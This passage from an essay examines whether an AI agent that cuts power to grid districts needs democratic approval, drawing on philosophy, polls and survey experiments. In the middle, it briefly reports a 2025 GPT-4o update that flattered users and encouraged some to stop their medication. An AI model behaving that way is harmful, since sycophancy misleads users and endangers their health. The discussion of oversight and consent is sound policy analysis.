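The argument that participation is the right remedy is less convincing. Its proponents think a process that gives oppressed groups effective representation is likely to reduce injustice, but they admit there may be better ways to do so. If the AI agent always cut off the poorest suburb, an enforceable rule against that would probably help its residents more than a seat on a committee.

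Himmelreich doesn't conclude that existing institutions are good enough. He wants the administrative and executive parts of government to become more democratic, and says the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". For the grid, that might mean a regulator that has to hear residents and give reasons before it lets the agent act alone. At present, no such body normally reviews a change of control software, so public review that he would see as duplicating existing oversight may instead fill a gap in it.

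### Whether the old mandate covers the agent

Stone and Mittelstadt both hold the opposing view that a new party or a new power needs fresh approval. Suppose you give a neighbour your keys so that she can feed your cat while you are away. She needn't ring you if she buys a better tin opener, but she should if she gives the keys to a company that sends a different employee every day, even if the cat eats better than before.

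An operator with a general legal mandate to manage emergencies could make several changes that differ in the same way.

| What the operator installs | Does the old mandate cover it? |
|---|---|
| A faster relay with a fixed setting that the regulator can read | Yes |
| Software that suggests cuts to control-room staff | Probably, because staff still decide |
| An agent that makes cuts alone, in an order the regulator has approved | Arguably, because regulators already allow automatic disconnection |
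| An agent that works out for itself which district to cut off | Probably not |
| The same agent, when its developer can change how it chooses by remote update | No, because a new party now shares the power |

The operator could dispute the answer in the fourth row, which is the invented example. Legislators did not foresee most of the equipment on today's grid, and nobody held a new vote when computers replaced paper switching plans. Requiring fresh approval for every unforeseen device would leave the legislature little time for other work.

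The more important question is whether the legislators' reasons for granting the mandate still apply. They left emergencies to the operator's judgement, which in practice meant the judgement of trained people whom a regulator could question afterwards. This arrangement still holds when a computer displays a switching plan, but not when an agent picks the district itself, because the staff may be unable to explain its choice.

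A legislature could provide for fresh approval without a referendum on each product. It could pass one statute setting the conditions under which any operator may let an AI system cut off customers, and the regulator could apply the statute to each system after a hearing. Himmelreich could accept this, since it makes an administrative body more democratic without asking 2 million people to attend meetings. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, favor participation more than he does, but even they consider democratic governance particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society. Emergency control of a grid has such effects, unlike the choice of software for scheduling tree-trimming.

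The hearing has to be able to end in a refusal. Maas and Moreno Inglés use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation". On its lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate citizens; in the middle, they consult them but don't have to listen; at the top, citizens share the decision or control it. Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that people invited to help design an AI system often can't choose to have no system. If the operator has already signed a five-year contract, a hearing is probably no higher than the middle of the ladder.

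### Who votes when a blackout crosses a border

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It supports the complaint that the operator decides while residents bear the risk, but it is difficult to apply to grids because a local decision can affect people in other countries. On 4 November 2006, a German grid company switched off a high-voltage line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. Other lines overloaded, and about 15 million households lost power, some as far away as Spain.

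Suppose the operator's grid connects to a neighbouring region of 3 million people in another country. If the agent reacts too slowly, a blackout may spread to them, so the decision to install it affects them too. If the principle requires an equal vote for everyone affected, they can outvote the operator's 2 million customers. They would have good reason to support an agent that cuts off the operator's districts at the first sign of trouble, because this would stop the blackout from reaching them without cutting their own power.

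The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. If each neighbour has a tenth as much at stake as each customer, the neighbours' 3 million votes count as 300,000, and they can't outvote the customers. But someone has to determine whether the right fraction is a tenth or a half, and both regions will want to choose that person.

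Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can list the people a decision will affect before the vote, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Giving a vote to everyone who might be affected avoids this circularity, but he thought that would include practically everybody in the world. A blackout in the operator's city, for example, could stop a factory that supplies parts to customers on another continent.

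A rival principle gives votes only to people who must obey the body that makes the decision. This keeps the list of voters manageable, since the operator's legislature governs only its own residents. But it gives 3 million people who live elsewhere no say over whether they lose power.

Much of the difficulty comes from treating approval of the agent as a single decision. How the operator shares out power cuts among its own districts is mostly a matter for its own residents. Both regions have a stake in how much disruption it may pass on to its neighbours and how quickly it must disconnect from them, and the two legislatures or their regulators could settle those limits by mutual agreement. European grid companies already follow common emergency rules, which regulators could build on. The 3 million neighbours would then have an indirect say over the part of the agent's behaviour that endangers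 them, but not over whether the riverside or the hill district loses power first.

### A majority against people on ventilators

Suppose the 2 million customers vote, and 3,000 of them depend on ventilators or similar equipment at home. Each customer has an equal vote, but the 3,000 can change the result only if the other 1,997,000 are split by no more than 3,000 votes. They would also be outnumbered in every later vote about power cuts. Most voters lose on some issues and win on others, which makes losing easier to accept. A group that always loses on its most important issue benefits much less from having an equal vote.

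Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that a majority's choice isn't the same as the public interest. Everyone has an interest in being safe, but most people may not recognise a threat to a small group's safety. They mention quadratic voting, which lets people cast more votes on what matters most to them. The credits needed rise with the square of the number of votes, so one vote takes one credit, two take four and ten take a hundred.

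Quadratic voting would help the 3,000 customers on ventilators, though perhaps not enough. If each spends a hundred credits to vote against the agent, each gets ten votes, for a total of 30,000. But if the other two million or so customers spend one credit each and favour the agent by 51 to 49 per cent, their majority is about 40,000 votes, and the people on ventilators still lose by about 10,000. As Cohen and Suzor say, the method can't restrain a majority that is strongly opposed to fair treatment.

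Wielinga and Buijsman think majority voting alone is unlikely to be sufficient, and they call for representation that gives minorities a voice and gives it due weight. The regulator could reserve a seat on an advisory board for people who use medical equipment at home, and be required to answer their objections in writing. This would at least ensure that their concerns were raised, but on a board of fifteen, the other fourteen members could still outvote their representative.

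Constitutions protect minorities by guaranteeing some rights that a majority cannot take away. People on ventilators could have a legal right to a backup battery, a warning when time allows, and power lines that are among the last the agent cuts. The operator could then install the agent over their objections, but no vote could remove these protections. Because these rights are weaker than a veto, they can be honored while keeping the grid working.

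This minority might support the agent. A ventilator with an eight-hour battery will keep working through a mistaken one-hour cut but not through a day-long blackout. If the agent makes long blackouts much rarer, ventilator users may want it more than anyone, and a campaign to block it on their behalf could put them in more danger. The operator or the regulator would have to ask them whether they want it.

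### The demand for "strong public buy-in"

The best-known recent demand for public approval concerned AI far more capable than a grid agent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

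The statement covers development, not what an operator may install, so an ordinary grid agent falls outside it. It also doesn't specify what share of the public must agree, which might be 51 per cent or two-thirds, or whether the public means Americans or everyone. "Buy-in" could mean a vote or just favourable opinion polls, which would show acceptance but not authorisation. A legislature would have to settle these points, though a statement short enough for such different people to sign probably had to leave them open.

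Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, criticised the statement partly because he didn't think anyone could turn it into policy. He also doubted that scientists could show superintelligence to be safe without building it. An approved institution would have to do that, he thought, and would then hold an alarming amount of power. More generally, he thinks democratic governments should react to problems as they appear instead of trying to pre-empt them, because officials who legislate early have to guess what will go wrong.

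The history of the American grid gives Ball some support. Reliability standards were voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress made them mandatory two years later, with a real failure to learn from. But people in the industry had been asking for mandatory standards for years before the blackout. Congress was able to react because the country recovered, and it couldn't react to the kind of failure the signatories fear, from which nobody would recover.

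A grid agent falls between these cases. A regulator can respond sensibly to a mistaken one-hour power cut by changing the agent's settings, but a week-long blackout in winter could kill many people before any legislature met.

Other critics doubt that the public should decide such things. An essay published by Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, responds to the common objection that democracies move slowly, change course on a whim and ignore expert advice. Its author, who is writing a book on democratising AI, grants that democratic institutions are highly imperfect and looks to truth-seeking journalists and activists to improve them. This is a fair answer for a decision that takes two years, such as whether to allow AI emergency control. It doesn't justify a public vote during an emergency, which hardly anyone suggests.

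### Withdrawing permission later

With approval beforehand, people have to judge the agent when they know least about it. After a year of operation, they know which districts lost power and for how long. Being able to object then, and to have the agent switched off, may matter more than a vote at the start.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assesses six arrangements for governing AI. The paper distinguishes an outside body's authority to correct or halt a system from affected people's practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions, a criterion Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. The idea that democratic approval can take the place of consent treats the two as one. American courts' use of sentencing software such as COMPAS rates adequately on outside authority. Wisconsin's supreme court barred judges from letting COMPAS determine a sentence,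 and several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools. It rates worse on the power of affected people, because defendants can't inspect the software or contest its inputs, and can challenge it only through a general appeal. Across the six cases, the power to halt a system seemed to depend more on good institutional design, while affected people's position was more consistently weak. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

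The grid could end up in the same position. A regulator might have full authority to switch off the agent, while a resident of the riverside district who has had four power cuts this year has no way to make the regulator investigate them.

Cohen and Suzor set out what residents would need to contest an AI agent's decisions. They have to be able to organise, because one household with a complaint is easy to ignore. Powers have to be separate, so that the operator doesn't judge complaints about its own agent. And residents need information from someone other than the operator, such as an auditor with access to the agent's logs. Some people contest AI without any of this. In San Francisco, activists stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Residents can't physically stop a grid agent this way, so the formal routes matter more.

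*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for a "credible second look", with impartial review, published timelines, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. Correcting the rule matters because paying one household for food spoiled in a power cut would not stop an AI agent from repeatedly choosing the same suburb for outages.

Single complaints may not reveal such a pattern. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting reports from the people a system affects, combining them over time, and acting when they point to a system-wide problem. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects works roughly like this. A regulator could do the same for power cuts and announce in advance that if any district loses power more than twice as often as the average without a good engineering reason, the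 agent will go back to making recommendations until someone has found out why.

Dai and colleagues open with the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that it flattered them and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew it after about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that the complaints worked without any formal system because the fault affected almost everyone and made for funny posts. Complaints about a fault that affected only 3,000 households would probably not have spread in the same way.

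OpenAI could also withdraw the update easily, because the previous version still existed and nobody relied on the new one for essentials such as heating. A grid operator can probably return to last month's version of its agent just as quickly, but returning to human control gets harder over time. In the first year, the staff who used to make the cuts still work there. After five years, some have retired and the rest are out of practice. The operator may also have connected so many batteries and solar farms that people can no longer balance the system unaided. Turning the agent off at that point may cause a blackout, even if the regulator ordered it to prevent one.

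So withdrawal is practical only while there is a safe alternative to return to and someone independent can discover the harm in time to act. Even then, it does not help anyone who has already died. It also leaves residents to prove that the agent is bad, whereas a requirement for prior approval puts the burden of proof on the operator.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI medical devices before sale, and can recall them or withdraw the authorisation later. It had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025. According to Rost, the FDA also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes in advance, so that they can update a device without a new application each time. A grid regulator could approve an AI agent's updates in the same way, as long as they stayed within a plan submitted in advance.

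A regulator could also approve the agent for only two years. The operator would then have to return with its record and ask again, and residents wouldn't have to campaign to reopen the question. But the regulator can refuse renewal only if the grid can run without the agent. The permission would have to require the operator to keep enough trained staff to take over, and to prove regularly that they can, for instance by having them run the grid themselves for one day a month. That costs money every year, and new management looking for savings will be tempted to cut it first.

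## What people say in surveys

Pollsters often ask Americans about AI, but hardly ever about its use in infrastructure. The most direct evidence comes from *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which collected ratings of 100 uses of AI from 589 American adults. The scale ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

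### Electricity, water and air traffic

| Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Managing smart-city systems, such as traffic control, lighting or waste | 5.13 |
| Coordinating the emergency response to natural disasters | 4.41 |
| Triaging patients in hospital emergency departments | 3.75 |
| Determining eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 |
| Managing critical infrastructure like electricity and water | 3.51 |
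| Controlling air traffic without human oversight | 2.20 |
| Flying passenger planes without human pilots on board | 1.94 |

Electricity and water scored slightly below neutral, and air traffic control scored much lower. Only the air traffic item included the words "without human oversight", but the gap of 1.31 points can't be treated as the effect of removing oversight. The electricity item didn't mention oversight, so some people may have imagined staff approving each action while others imagined an agent acting alone. The two services also differ in other ways. For example, a mistake in air traffic control can kill hundreds of people in a minute. To isolate the effect of oversight, researchers would have to describe the same service with and without it, as some randomised comparisons of human and AI decision-makers do.

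The choice of verb may also affect the scores. Ten of the 100 uses came under critical infrastructure and public safety. The five that began with "using AI" all scored above 4, and the five that began with "allowing" or "relying on" all scored below 4. Eriksson and colleagues probably kept "allowing" for the more alarming uses, such as launching missiles, so the verb may not have caused the low scores. But "allowing" implies giving up control, and "using AI to help manage electricity" might well have scored higher than "allowing AI to manage" it.

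The disaster-response item is the closest to the agent in the invented example, because both involve emergencies, and respondents rated it more acceptable than unacceptable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, describes a 2020 survey in which more than 80 per cent of Americans supported risk-assessment technology for emergencies such as hurricanes, but only 36 per cent supported it for judging whether someone might break immigration law. People may be more willing to accept a machine that helps in a storm than one that judges them. An agent that cuts power to a district to prevent a blackout does some of both, because it also chooses who loses power.

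The electricity score is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Each participant rated 12 uses from a list of either 50 personal or 50 organisational ones, so about 70 people rated electricity and water. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error would be about half a point either way. The true average could then be neutral, and the differences between electricity, benefits and emergency triage would be too small to distinguish from chance.

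An average below 4 also doesn't show that most people object. If five people in eight rated the idea 5 and the other three rated it 1, the average would be 3.5 even though a majority found it acceptable. So the operator couldn't use the average to predict a vote.

### What the ratings depend on

Before they rated a use, participants ticked which of five qualities applied to it: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Eriksson and colleagues took the share of people who ticked each quality and fitted an equation to the 40 organisational uses that didn't concern how people treat AI systems themselves:

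acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

For electricity and water, 81 per cent ticked "risky", 39 per cent saw a benefit, 3 per cent ticked "dishonest", 29 per cent "unnatural" and 49 per cent "reduces accountability". The equation then gives:

5.92 − 1.328 + 0.410 − 0.068 − 0.760 − 0.485 ≈ 3.69

The actual rating was 3.51, so the prediction is fairly close. Perceived risk takes off the most, about 1.3 points.

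The same calculation gives 2.69 for air traffic control, which is half a point too high. Risk explains little of the predicted gap between air traffic control and electricity and water, because similar shares of people called AI risky in each (85 and 81 per cent). The largest part comes from dishonesty, which 20 per cent ticked for air traffic control and 3 per cent for electricity and water. It isn't obvious what is dishonest about an unsupervised control tower, and with about 70 people rating each use, the difference is only about a dozen people. The difference in accountability is easier to understand, since 68 per cent thought unsupervised air traffic control would reduce it, compared with 49 per cent for electricity and water. The rest of the gap may be an objection to missing oversight that none of the five boxes covered, or it may be noise.

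All of the five terms except benefit are statistically significant. People may still consider benefits when they judge a public service. Across all 100 uses, few people tended to call the beneficial ones unnatural, so an equation fitted to 40 cases can't easily separate the effect of benefit from that of unnaturalness.

The five qualities account for 97 per cent of the variation among the organisational uses, and for 91 per cent when the model predicts each of the 100 uses from the other 99. But this doesn't prove that perceived risk causes disapproval, because the same people ticked the boxes and then gave the ratings. Somebody who dislikes AI on the grid may tick "risky" for that reason. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by averaging the ticks of people who found a use acceptable with those of people who didn't, so that neither side's attitude could drive the result. The five qualities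 then explained 46.6 per cent of the variation, which is still substantial but about half as much.

If the equation were causal, halving the share of people who think the agent is risky would raise the rating by about two-thirds of a point, whether the operator did it by making the agent safer or by advertising.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Perhaps people who find AI frightening want their own army to have it. Some residents might similarly want an AI agent to defend their grid against other people's agents.

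### Letting AI make the final decision

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey that dealt more directly with human control. Researchers questioned 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about five kinds of decision: whom to hire, who gets a loan, which students a college admits, which prisoners get parole and which patients have a medical procedure first. For each one, fewer than one in ten people would let AI decide without human supervision. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent would keep AI out of it altogether. More people would let AI assist than decide unsupervised, but they were still a minority: 34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole.

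All five decisions judge an individual, so the results apply most directly to hospitals and benefits offices. All five also leave time for a person to decide. A parole board loses little if a case waits a few days for a human decision, but the control room in the invented example may have twenty seconds to prevent a blackout. Someone who insists on a human decision about parole might accept an automatic power cut after hearing about the harm a delay would cause, or might find it worse because it affects so many people at once.

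The same survey found much wider agreement about disclosure. Seventy-six per cent wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. European and American law may let an operator install a grid agent without telling its customers. Most customers would probably be unhappy to learn this if they consider a power cut a decision about them.

In Switzerland, acceptance of AI fell as it became more familiar. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys that put the same questions to 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent. When respondents chose among four levels of control, from a human deciding alone to AI deciding alone, support for a human deciding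 alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent.

The fall doesn't show that ChatGPT changed anybody's mind, because much else happened in those 17 months, including a surge in news coverage of AI. What people mean by "AI" may also have changed. Both surveys introduced it with examples such as Siri and self-driving cars, but by 2023 many respondents were presumably thinking of chatbots. The fall still matters to an operator that relies on an old survey. If a company had measured support in January 2022 and installed an agent in September 2023, its figures could already have been out of date.

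### Pace, hacking and regulation in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several pollsters asked Americans about AI while the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (2026). Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar question that registered voters were asked in January.

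| Poll | What the question was about | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI | 60% | 30% | 6% | – |
| Pew, February | AI's advance | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP and NORC, September | AI's development | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The share who said "too fast" was nearly the same in all three polls, despite a summer of AI security incidents. The other answers varied more. In Pew's poll, 16 per cent were "not sure", and smaller shares than in the other polls said "about right" or "too slow". Some people who say the pace is "about right" may have no opinion and pick the answer that sounds most moderate.

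Even a single pollster can get different results from similar questions. YouGov (2026) found in a poll of 9–11 May that 71 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. When it asked a similar question three weeks later, 71 per cent of Democrats said so, but only 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents, so the overall figure must have been lower than 71 per cent.

A question with only two answers can produce a much larger majority. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. But few people will say they oppose being careful, and the same voters might disagree sharply about whether a two-year trial of an AI agent on the power grid was careful or too cautious.

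ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, a few weeks after the Australian government disclosed the breach of its Medicare portal. In *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, they report that 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems. The question didn't cover operators using AI to run those systems, so a resident who answered "high risk" might want no AI near the grid, or might want the operator to buy the best AI defences available. About two-thirds also opposed building new data centres, and opposition was higher for sites in their own community.

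Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Rutgers found that 59 per cent wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25 per cent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. About eight in ten told AP and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that people wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely.

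But the public has little faith in the institutions that would regulate AI. In Fox's January poll, 63 per cent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to do so, and about four in ten respondents to the AP and NORC poll trusted neither major party on the issue. A regulator could therefore approve the grid agent under a clear statute after a fair hearing, and many residents might still believe that the operator had no right to the authority it was given. More polling wouldn't make the approval legitimate in their eyes.

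### More use and more worry

Americans are using AI more but remain largely negative about it. In the Rutgers surveys, the share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in late 2024 to 72 per cent in the summer of 2026. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily personal use grew from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, while the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 per cent.

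The share of people who told Rutgers that AI made them angry grew from 19 to 30 per cent over nearly the same period as the rise in use. Pew found in June 2026 that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the more concerned had outnumbered the more excited by about two to one (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). Attitudes haven't worsened steadily, though. Gallup (2026) reports that they improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

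Many of the people who use AI most are worried about its effects. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of February and March, 34 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, and 23 per cent expected a positive one. Nearly half of the daily users in the Rutgers survey were worried. Some of them may use AI because they have to, since 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required it.

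Using AI doesn't show consent to it. A woman who asks a chatbot for recipes, or whose employer makes her summarise meetings with one, hasn't accepted AI in general, still less an agent that can cut off services to her district. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI rated its uses as more acceptable, but the correlation was modest (0.22), and people who already like a technology tend to try it first. An operator can't assume that residents will come to accept the agent once it is running, because people sometimes grow less tolerant of a technology as they live with it, as interviewers found during the sonic-boom tests of 1964.

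### Surveys in other countries

British polls on AI in public services have mostly covered health and transport, not electricity or water. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports the results of an Opinium survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for Nesta, an innovation charity. Thirty-eight per cent were comfortable with AI in the National Health Service and 37 per cent with AI in transport. Many wanted the public to have a greater say in decisions.

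In the same survey, 41 per cent believed that AI is dangerous and should stay out of the public sector, and 29 per cent thought it should be widely adopted. The first statement combines two claims, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous but would still use it to spot tumours has no good way to answer.

*Public backs AI in services, but demands strong rules* (Knowles, 2026) reports more positive views than Nesta's survey did. It describes a survey of 2,000 UK residents commissioned by ICS.AI, a company that sells AI to public bodies. Forty-seven per cent believed that AI would improve services, and 60 per cent said it could make them more accessible. These figures don't contradict Nesta's, because a person can expect faster service from an AI system and still not trust the council to use it responsibly.

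American results may not carry over to other countries, so a German grid company would be unwise to rely on a survey of about 70 Americans. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2019 study in which 67 per cent of respondents in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 50 per cent in the United States, 48 per cent in Britain and 38 per cent in Germany.

### Wording, knowledge and permission

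How pollsters recruit respondents can matter more than what they ask. Roser compares only surveys that recruited people at random, because anyone can sign up to an opt-in panel and the answers can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent did. Neither the Rutgers survey nor the one by Eriksson and colleagues used a random sample, although both matched their participants to the population on several characteristics. A moderate error probably wouldn't change Rutgers' conclusion, since fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision. The score of 3.51 for electricity and water is so close to neutral that a small bias could have put it on the wrong side of neutral.

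Even with a good sample, a poll's wording can affect its results. When Quinnipiac University asked in September 2026 how concerned people were that AI could threaten human survival, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. A month later, 33 per cent told ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. A newspaper could accurately report that about three-quarters of Americans are concerned or that two-thirds don't see a high risk.

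Answers also depend on whom the question is about. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Nearly 49 per cent saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 35 per cent saw it as that risky for the average American.

The operator in the invented example could get very different results by describing the same agent in two ways:

- Should the electricity company use AI to help prevent a citywide blackout?
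- Should the electricity company let AI cut off your home without asking a person first?

Both questions describe the agent truthfully. A fairer question would include both the blackouts the agent might prevent and the districts it might cut off by mistake, along with how often each happens now. That question would be a paragraph long, and many respondents would skim it.

Most of them would also know very little to begin with. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 per cent, about what they would get by guessing if everyone had to choose an answer. Among daily users, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49 per cent. People probably know no more about electricity grids. Someone who doesn't know that automatic relays have been disconnecting whole areas for decades may think the agent would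 be the first machine with this power, and object for that reason.

People's objections can be worth hearing even if they don't understand the technology. A resident who knows nothing about neural networks can still be right that her suburb always loses power first. But if ten minutes with an engineer would change her mind, the operator learns little from her original answer.

Even if a well-informed sample had answered a fair question, their answers would not have counted as permission, because the respondents didn't know the operator would treat them as a decision. They couldn't attach conditions, such as a battery for a neighbour on a ventilator, or withdraw their answers when the developer changed the agent. The operator could also ignore an unfavourable result, or reword the question and try again.

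A poll could ask people whether their permission is necessary, as well as whether they approve. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) comes closest to this, since it examines what the British public expects about consent when the health service uses AI. A pollster might ask whether a power company should have to win a vote before it installs an AI agent on the grid. Some people would probably like the agent and still want the vote, while others would dislike it but leave the choice to engineers. If 80 per cent wanted a vote, a legislature would have a good political reason to hold one, but the operator's moral duty would still depend on the arguments about risk and power.

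Polls are more useful for testing an operator's claims about consent. If an operator says its customers' silence shows agreement, a survey showing that half of them had never heard of the AI agent, or that most of those who had heard of it objected, would refute the claim. A favourable survey supports the operator less, because customers may have approved of a system that only advises the control room, while the one the operator bought acts on its own.

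## Experiments and citizens' panels

Randomised experiments can show whether the way a grid operator reaches a decision changes what people think of it, which polls about AI on the grid can't easily do. Researchers describe the same decision to several groups, change only who made it or how, and compare the answers. Because chance determines who reads which version, a large difference between the groups is probably due to what the researchers changed. Only 12.4 per cent of the 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* used survey experiments, which, like polls, measure only perceived legitimacy.

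### Politicians, an AI system or both

In April 2019, researchers in Germany ran an early experiment of this kind on a political decision. They gave 572 volunteers from an online panel a text of about 250 words on how the European Union divides its annual budget. In one version politicians decided alone, in another an AI system decided alone, and in the third the system proposed a budget and politicians passed it. The participants rated the process and the decision on five-point scales. The table shows how far ratings of the two AI versions differed from ratings of the politicians-only version.

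| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can influence the process | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| The decision will achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| I accept the decision | −0.35 | about 0 |

All four differences for AI alone were statistically significant, but for the mixed version only the difference in people's sense that they could influence the decision was. So letting politicians make the final decision nearly restored the other three measures. Even when politicians decided alone, people felt they had little influence, with an average rating of only 1.90 out of 5.

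AI scored lower than politicians on achieving goals, although the researchers had expected the opposite and the text said the AI would use all available data to deliver the best results. Participants also rated the mixed process almost as automated as the one without politicians (4.16 and 4.52 out of 5). If residents see human approval in a control room the same way, an operator may get less credit than it expects for keeping a person in charge.

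The results do not apply directly to a power grid. Nearly 60 per cent of the participants had a degree, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Setting a budget takes months, whereas an emergency power cut may take seconds. The agent in the invented example also replaces unelected control-room staff, so residents might feel that they lose less influence than the German participants did.

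Later experiments extend the German one but do not strictly replicate it, because they changed the country, the decision and the questions. In Finland, researchers asked 3,245 citizens and 842 senior officials about algorithms in child protection. Decisions seemed more legitimate to respondents when the algorithm was transparent and when a person had discretion over the outcome.

A Norwegian experiment produced less favourable results for systems that only assist. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (fAIrgov, 2025), a collection of summaries from a research project on AI in government, reports the experiment, in which König and Arnesen (2025) questioned 4,569 people. Participants read about a teacher assessing students or an official dividing money among schools. When the public servant used AI, participants saw them as colder and less competent, which made the decision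 less acceptable. The effect was stronger for the teacher, who deals with people directly, so it might be fairly weak for a control room and stronger for a benefits office.

fAIrgov also summarises an experiment in which people tended to consider officials' technical expertise less important once the officials used AI. Customers who think a grid agent has made the staff's expertise unnecessary are unlikely to object when the operator stops paying for training.

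A 2025 experiment on AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement dealt more directly with control. Participants trusted the government more when they read that AI made it efficient, but they also felt they had less control. When the text stressed that AI decisions might be hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. An operator that advertises only the blackouts its AI agent prevents may therefore gain trust, then lose it when residents learn that nobody can run the grid without the agent.

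Direct experience of AI may not change people's views either. Researchers recruited more than 1,500 American workers for paid online tasks and randomly gave them either a human employer or an algorithm that hired them and assigned the work. Over three rounds of questions, the researchers found no evidence that working for the algorithm changed workers' support for AI in public policy.

### Telling people about safeguards

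An operator might hope to win support by explaining how carefully it has set up its agent. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest describe two Belgian survey experiments that tested this approach. The first had twelve groups, some of which read that a government AI project complied with the law, followed ethical principles or limited the data it collected. The second had eight groups and covered human oversight, non-discrimination and technical robustness.

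In their 2023 results, this information had little or no effect on trust or on support for the projects. People's existing trust in government and AI and existing worries about privacy predicted their answers much better. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Finnish result. The Finnish researchers varied how officials made a decision, while the Belgian participants read assurances about a project, and people may discount assurances from a body that wants their approval.

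A leaflet saying that the grid agent complies with the AI Act would therefore probably change few minds. That is frustrating for a careful operator, but it also means that a careless one can't easily gain trust with the same leaflet.

### Having a say and losing

Consultation might make a decision easier to accept even when it doesn't change the decision. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) credits Arras and Braun with showing by experiment that inclusive consultation can make regulation more legitimate. But other researchers cite Arras and Braun's 2018 study on why regulators involve stakeholders, so the experimental finding may be someone else's.

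Rasmussen and Reher (2022) provide firmer evidence from survey experiments in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, which tested whether consulting interest groups makes policy seem more legitimate to citizens. The benefit shrank when some types of group took part more than others. A grid operator that heard from factory owners and software companies but not from patients' groups would therefore gain less from its consultation.

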